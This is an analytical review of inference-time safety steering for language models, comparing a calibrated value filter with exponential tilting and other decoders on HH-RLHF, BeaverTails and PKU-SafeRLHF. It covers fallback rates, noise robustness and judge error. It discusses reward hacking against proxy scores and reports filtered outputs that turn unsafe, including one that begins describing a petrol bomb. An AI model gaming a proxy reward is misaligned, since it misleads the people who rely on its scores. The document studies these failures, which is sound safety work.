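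A controlled test used 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy score that was misleading only for the top 5%. From around 50 responses onward, sampling with a tuned λ gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. Other tests used small reward models trained on preference labels, a quarter of which were wrong in some runs. When best-of-N peaked and then declined, a tuned λ reached the peak without the decline. The best λ was zero when the proxy score was always at odds with the trusted score.

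These experiments select among complete responses, which a developer can reweight for any λ without generating new text. A token-level tilt writes different text at each strength, so tuning it means generating and scoring new responses for every λ. The same strength also has to work for all prompts, whereas Hsu and colleagues adapt the weights to each prompt's score distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends calibration to an ensemble of reward models and tunes each model's weight to reduce reward hacking.

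### The sampling algorithm

Once the developer has set c, the value filter does not need to compute normalised probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues draw up to K tokens from the base policy and keep the first that passes, with K = 40 in the main experiments. To save time, they draw one token first and the other K − 1 only if it fails. The accepted token is an exact sample from the filtered policy, because candidates are drawn in proportion to their base probabilities and the filter discards only those below the threshold.

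All K candidates fail with probability (1 − Z_c)^K, where Z_c is the accepted mass, and the decoder then falls back on the candidate with the highest estimate. For K = 40 and Z_c = 0.01, that probability is 67%.

This fallback goes back to picking the option with the highest estimate, which is the choice most exposed to overestimation because that estimate is likely to contain a large positive error. Stopping the response or giving a fixed refusal would avoid ranking options by their estimates, but would make the model less helpful.

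The fallback can also have no effect. The candidates are independent draws, so the same token can appear many times. If the base policy gives one token a probability of 0.99, there is a 67% chance that all 40 draws are that token. In that case, the fallback outputs the token that the filter just rejected.

### Fallback rates and running cost

The table shows the fallback rates that Einbinder and colleagues measured with 40 candidates. They do not define the unit, but the standard errors match those of a proportion calculated from 200 responses, so each rate is probably the share of responses that used the fallback at least once.

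| Dataset | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.45 | α = 0.65 | α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.680 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| BeaverTails | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.075 |

The fallback rate was about 0.7 on HH-RLHF at α = 0.85 and below 0.1 in every other setting, including the runs with 10, 20 and 80 candidates. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high α because it allows the filter to change up to 85% of safe responses.

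More candidates did not help on HH-RLHF. At α = 0.85, the rate was 0.700 with 10 candidates and 0.715 with 80. If about 5% of the probability had passed the filter at the difficult steps, going from 10 to 80 candidates would have cut the chance of a fallback at each of those steps from 60% to under 2%. Probably almost none of it passed, so lowering the threshold would reduce the fallback rate more than adding candidates would.

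Decoding speed depends mostly on how often the filter rejects the first token. The model has to process a candidate token to estimate its value, but it would have to process an accepted token anyway to predict the next one. Accepting the first draw therefore adds little computation beyond running the small value network. On HH-RLHF with 40 candidates, speed fell from 68.9 tokens per second at α = 0.05 to 44.7 at α = 0.85. On BeaverTails it fell from 70.0 to 53.7.

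| Candidates K (HH-RLHF) | Tokens per second, α = 0.05 | Tokens per second, α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0 | 48.8 |
| 20 | 70.3 | 47.7 |
| 40 | 68.9 | 44.7 |
| 80 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

Einbinder and colleagues found that the filter ran about as fast as the tilt and the other baselines, though slightly slower at the strictest settings. A version they built on vLLM, a software library for running language models efficiently, was faster and ran at a similar speed for both values of α, but it slowed down as K increased. Larger values of K had no discernible effect on safety or helpfulness, so 10 candidates would have been enough in these tests.

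## What have experiments with noisy value estimates found?

Only one published experiment appears to compare the value filter with the exponential tilt while deliberately adding noise to the value estimates. In it, Einbinder and colleagues found the filter safer in 14 of 15 settings. But they ran the tilt at a strength of λ = 0.2, where errors in the estimates can hardly change the output. The result therefore reflects how strongly each rule steered the output more than how well it tolerated errors.

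### Models, data and baselines

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model with seven billion parameters, as the base policy. The prompts came from three public collections: Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the PKU-Alignment group's BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful, such as how to open all the fire hydrants in a town.

A second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged whether each response was safe. The researchers agreed with it on 91.4% of a balanced sample. At this level of agreement, the judge's error rates on safe and unsafe responses add up to about 17%, which would shrink a true difference of 10 percentage points between methods to a measured difference of about 8.3. The same judge also labelled the training data for the value classifier. If it consistently mistakes some kind of unsafe response for a safe one, the classifier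 learns the same mistake and the final scores do not reveal it.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three other steering methods, each using 40 candidates per token:

- Controlled Decoding, the exponential tilt;
- CARDS, the soft threshold that accepts some tokens below its cut-off;
- ARGS, which adds w times the value estimate to each candidate's base probability and picks the candidate with the highest total.

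A small error in the value estimate can change which token ARGS picks, even though ARGS has no exponential. Suppose one token has a base probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.5, and another has a base probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.9. At w = 1 both total 1.1, so the smallest error in either value determines the choice.

For the tilt, they tested five strengths, which the paper gives as β = 1/λ:

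| β | λ | Largest factor by which the odds between two tokens can change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 |

Four of the five λ values are mild, and only λ = 10 is in the range where exponentiation can turn a moderate error in the value estimate into a large change in what the model writes.

### How accurate was the value classifier?

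The classifier separated safe responses from unsafe ones well. Einbinder and colleagues averaged its token-by-token estimates over each quarter of a response and measured the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the results ranged from 0.938 to 0.964 across the three datasets. On HH-RLHF, the ROC-AUC was 0.985 for the shortest quarter of responses and between 0.906 and 0.918 for the rest, though the margins of error were wide.

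With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labelled 92% to 95% of responses correctly. Labelling every response safe would have been correct 80% to 88% of the time, since the reported precision and recall imply that about 12% of responses were unsafe on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails and about 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The classifier missed 22% to 47% of the unsafe responses, depending on the dataset and the quarter. The filter may miss fewer, because it reacts to a single low estimate rather than to an average over many tokens.

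The estimates were less reliable as probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.13 to 0.20.

Like the calibration error, the ROC-AUC does not show how well the classifier distinguishes between candidates for the same next token. A classifier that used only the prompt could reach a high ROC-AUC, because some prompts lead to unsafe responses far more often than others. But it would give every candidate the same estimate, so it could not steer the choice of token.

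A similar failure can happen in practice. Hen Davidov, one of the filter's inventors, released another value network for the same Mistral model. Its documentation, *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, warns that a network trained on hidden states from processing whole responses at once can classify well yet fail to steer generation. Those hidden states differ slightly from the ones computed during token-by-token generation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, so Davidov trained the released network on hidden states recorded during generation.

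### Safety, helpfulness and similarity

Without added noise, the filter had the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but not on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its responses were the most similar to the base model's on all three datasets. Each point in these comparisons is an average over 500 prompts.

The table gives the filter's results with 40 candidates. The parameter α is the share of safe responses that the calibrated filter may change. The safety and helpfulness figures appear to come from 200 prompts each, with standard errors of up to 0.027 for safety and about 0.035 for helpfulness.

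| α | HH-RLHF: safe | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.570 | 0.852 |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.475 | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.555 | 0.692 |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.450 | 0.442 | 0.900 | 0.560 | 0.482 |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.430 | 0.314 | 0.925 | 0.510 | 0.310 |
| 0.85 | 0.960 | 0.420 | 0.128 | 0.950 | 0.470 | 0.150 |

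On HH-RLHF, raising α from 0.05 to 0.65 made 13% more of the responses safe and 7% fewer of them helpful. The drop in helpfulness is at least partly due to how it was defined. Einbinder and colleagues told the judge to count a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the request was criminal, and to count refusals and safe substitutes as unhelpful. The filtered reply that answered a question about jewel theft with advice on appraising jewellery therefore counts as unhelpful. Any method that replaces harmful instructions with a refusal will score lower on this measure, whichever rule it uses.

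This may also explain the result on PKU-SafeRLHF. When Einbinder and colleagues split the HH-RLHF results, the filter's advantage came from prompts that the base model already answered safely. On those prompts, the other methods intervened more often than necessary, which lowered safety and helpfulness. On prompts where the base model's response was unsafe, the filter did about as well as the others. PKU-SafeRLHF has the largest share of unsafe responses, so fewer of its prompts could give the filter this advantage.

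Filtering can also make a response less safe. Einbinder and colleagues published six pairs of responses, chosen as illustrations, and in three of them the base model's response was safe and the filtered one was not. In one pair, the base model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered response began to describe one. This cannot happen with exact estimates, so these cases result from errors near the threshold. When the filter wrongly rejects a token, the model has to continue differently, and the classifier may fail to detect danger in the new continuation.

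### Shared random draws

The filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's, but the gap probably overstates how much further the other rules move from the base policy. At α = 0.05, 83% of the filtered responses on HH-RLHF matched the base model's exactly. Two independent samples from the same model would almost never match over hundreds of tokens, so the two runs must have used the same random draws. The filter keeps the first draw whenever its estimated value passes the threshold, so the two responses stay identical as long as every first draw passes.

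The Controlled Decoding baseline instead samples 40 candidates and picks one at random, so it would produce different text even at λ = 0, where its probabilities are the same as the base model's. ARGS always takes the candidate with the highest total, so it differs from a sampled response even when w is close to zero.

Einbinder and colleagues report that all three baselines changed every response. This is surprising for CARDS. At its lowest setting, its threshold for a prompt with an estimated value of 0.86 starts at 0.29 and falls to 0.05, so it should accept nearly every first draw. Its accept-or-reject step probably used extra random numbers, so the two runs no longer sampled with the same ones.

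A tilt could also preserve most of the base model's choices. A sampler that keeps as many of the base model's tokens as possible changes each one with a probability equal to the total variation distance between the base and tilted policies. If the candidates' value estimates differ from their mean by 0.02 on average, that probability is about 0.002 at λ = 0.2, and about two-thirds of 200-token responses would stay unchanged. At λ = 10, the same spread would change nearly all of them. The filter still has the advantage of changing nothing when every estimate is above the threshold. Comparing each method with a second, independent sample from the base model would show how much of the filter's lead comes from the shared draws.

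### Adding noise to the estimates

Einbinder and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the value estimates and ran both rules on all three datasets at five noise levels, including zero. The judge rated the filter's responses safer in 14 of the 15 settings.

As in the simulations with 50 tokens, the filter already did better without noise, when 92.5% to 93.5% of its responses were safe. It could therefore do better at every noise level even if it was more sensitive to noise.

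From no noise to the most noise, the share of safe responses changed as follows on the three datasets:

| Rule | Changes on the three datasets | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | +0.010, −0.060, −0.030 | −0.027 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.2 | −0.015, 0, −0.015 | −0.010 |

Safety fell more with the filter on average, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. Each safety rate has a standard error of about 0.02, so the standard error of a change between two rates is nearly 0.03 if the runs are independent. The largest drop, 0.060, is about two standard errors, and one result of that size among six is only weak evidence. The gap between the two average changes is 0.017, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.023.

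The 14 wins are also less independent than they look. All 15 settings used the same classifier and only three sets of prompts, and an advantage the filter has without noise reappears at every noise level.

### Why λ = 0.2 is a weak test

If the estimates lie between 0 and 1, a tilt at λ = 0.2 can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so errors in the estimates cannot have a large effect on the choice of any one token.

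Suppose two equally likely tokens have values of 0.9 and 0.7, and both estimates have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. At λ = 10, the noise lowers the probability of the better token from 0.88 to about 0.73. At λ = 0.2, the probability is 0.51 with or without noise.

The tilt also adds so little safety that noise could not remove much. At such a low strength, it nearly matches the whole-response optimum, which multiplies the odds of a safe response by e^λ. With exact estimates, it would raise the share of safe responses from 76% to 79.5%, or from 86% to 88.2%. If noise made the estimates worthless, the tilt would roughly return to the base policy, and the safe share would fall by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The measured losses of 1.5, 0 and 1.5 points are therefore compatible with both perfect robustness and complete failure of the steering.

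The filter started near 93%, roughly 7 to 17 points above the base model's rates of 76% to 86%. It lost more points than the tilt did, but it probably kept a large part of its gain on at least two of the datasets. This is modest evidence that a threshold can still help when estimates are noisy, but not evidence that an exponential would have done worse at the same level of safety.

A more informative experiment would add the same noise to a tilt at λ = 2 and λ = 10, and set the filter's threshold so that both rules are equally safe without noise. It would also need more prompts, because with a safety rate near 83%, a change of two percentage points equals two standard errors only when each setting has about 2,800 independent responses.

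### How the baseline reweights its candidates

Another reason for caution about the tilt's results is that Einbinder and colleagues' version of Controlled Decoding may not sample from the exponential tilt, depending on how the code implements it. They describe the method as sampling 40 tokens from the base policy, multiplying "their probabilities" by exp(V̂/β), and choosing from that set.

Two versions are sound, and both come close to the tilt when there are enough candidates. The code can treat every draw as a separate candidate and weight it by exp(λV̂) alone, because likely tokens already appear more often among the draws. Alternatively, it can list each distinct token once and weight it by π · exp(λV̂).

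But if the code keeps repeated draws and also multiplies each by its base probability, that probability counts twice. With many candidates, the result approaches π² · exp(λV̂). Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely tokens. The table shows the consequence for the four-token example at λ = 0.2:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | TV from base policy |
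|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.419 | 0.302 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.021 |
| Base probability counted twice | 0.549 | 0.297 | 0.124 | 0.029 | 0.149 |

The double counting would move the distribution seven times as far as the tilt does. The baseline would mostly test low-temperature sampling, and noise in the value estimates would matter even less. The double counting could make the baseline look safer or less safe, depending on whether the model's most likely tokens tend to lead to safe responses. The tilt would matter much more at λ = 10, so the distortion is most serious at the lower strength used in the noise test.

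It is unclear from the published description which version they ran. Anyone repeating the experiment could check an implementation by setting λ to zero, since a correct one would then reproduce the base policy's probabilities.

### Other evidence

No independent replications or public reviews of these experiments have come to light. No other study appears to vary both the tilt strength and the size of the value errors and compare the results with a hard threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a similar gap in research on sampling whole responses, which mostly assumes an accurate verifier. The paper identifies only a few analyses that account for verifier mistakes.

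In the closest experiment on another task, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward that guides ARGS. They compared the raw reward with a version passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a threshold and nearly flat far from it. With a threshold of 3, a standard sigmoid turns rewards of 0.9 and 1 into 0.11 and 0.12, and a reward of 5 into 0.88. The sigmoid nearly removes small errors far from the threshold, much as a filter does.

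They scored the responses with the original reward, without noise:

| Test | Raw reward, with noise | Sigmoid, with noise | Sigmoid, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

The sigmoid version performed almost as well with noise as without it, which supports the idea that a threshold-like score can be robust. The comparison does not include the raw reward without noise, so it is unclear whether the raw version was more sensitive to noise or already worse without it. The filter's noise test has the same problem. ARGS also adds the score to a probability instead of exponentiating it, so the experiment does not test exponential amplification of errors.

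*SPECS* (2025) tested a method that uses a small model's drafts to speed up mathematical reasoning. The paper added noise with a variance of 0.01 to the reward without readjusting the method's settings, and the method remained competitive with a search using the large model. The paper tested only one noise level and did not compare a threshold with a tilt.

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a reward to decide whether to accept a reasoning step from a small model or have a larger one write it. The paper defines several acceptance rules, including a hard threshold and a logistic curve that approaches the hard threshold as it gets steeper. Running these rules on the same noisy reward would show whether a soft threshold works better than a hard one. But none of the rules is an exponential tilt, and a stronger model rewrites any wrongly rejected step,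 so an error does less harm than it would in safety filtering.

Davidov's value network provides a larger, though not independent, test of the filter on 2,178 HH-RLHF prompts that were not used to train the network or the base model's steering. The network predicts the probability of an unsafe ending, so the recommended cut-off of 0.3 corresponds to c = 0.7. With eight candidates per token, the filter reduced the share of unsafe responses from 46.2% to 35.9%, a drop of nearly seven standard errors. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell from 0.532 to 0.466.

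In the same test, a threshold calibrated to limit unnecessary interventions hardly improved safety. That threshold was about 0.80 on the network's scale (c = 0.2), and the filter rarely intervened. Thresholds of 0.7 and above performed about the same as the base model or slightly worse. Davidov did not run an exponential tilt with this network, so it is still unknown how the two methods compare at equal safety.

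Liu et al. and Zhou et al. found that strong tilts lowered reward or accuracy, but neither study tested a value filter with the same flawed estimates.
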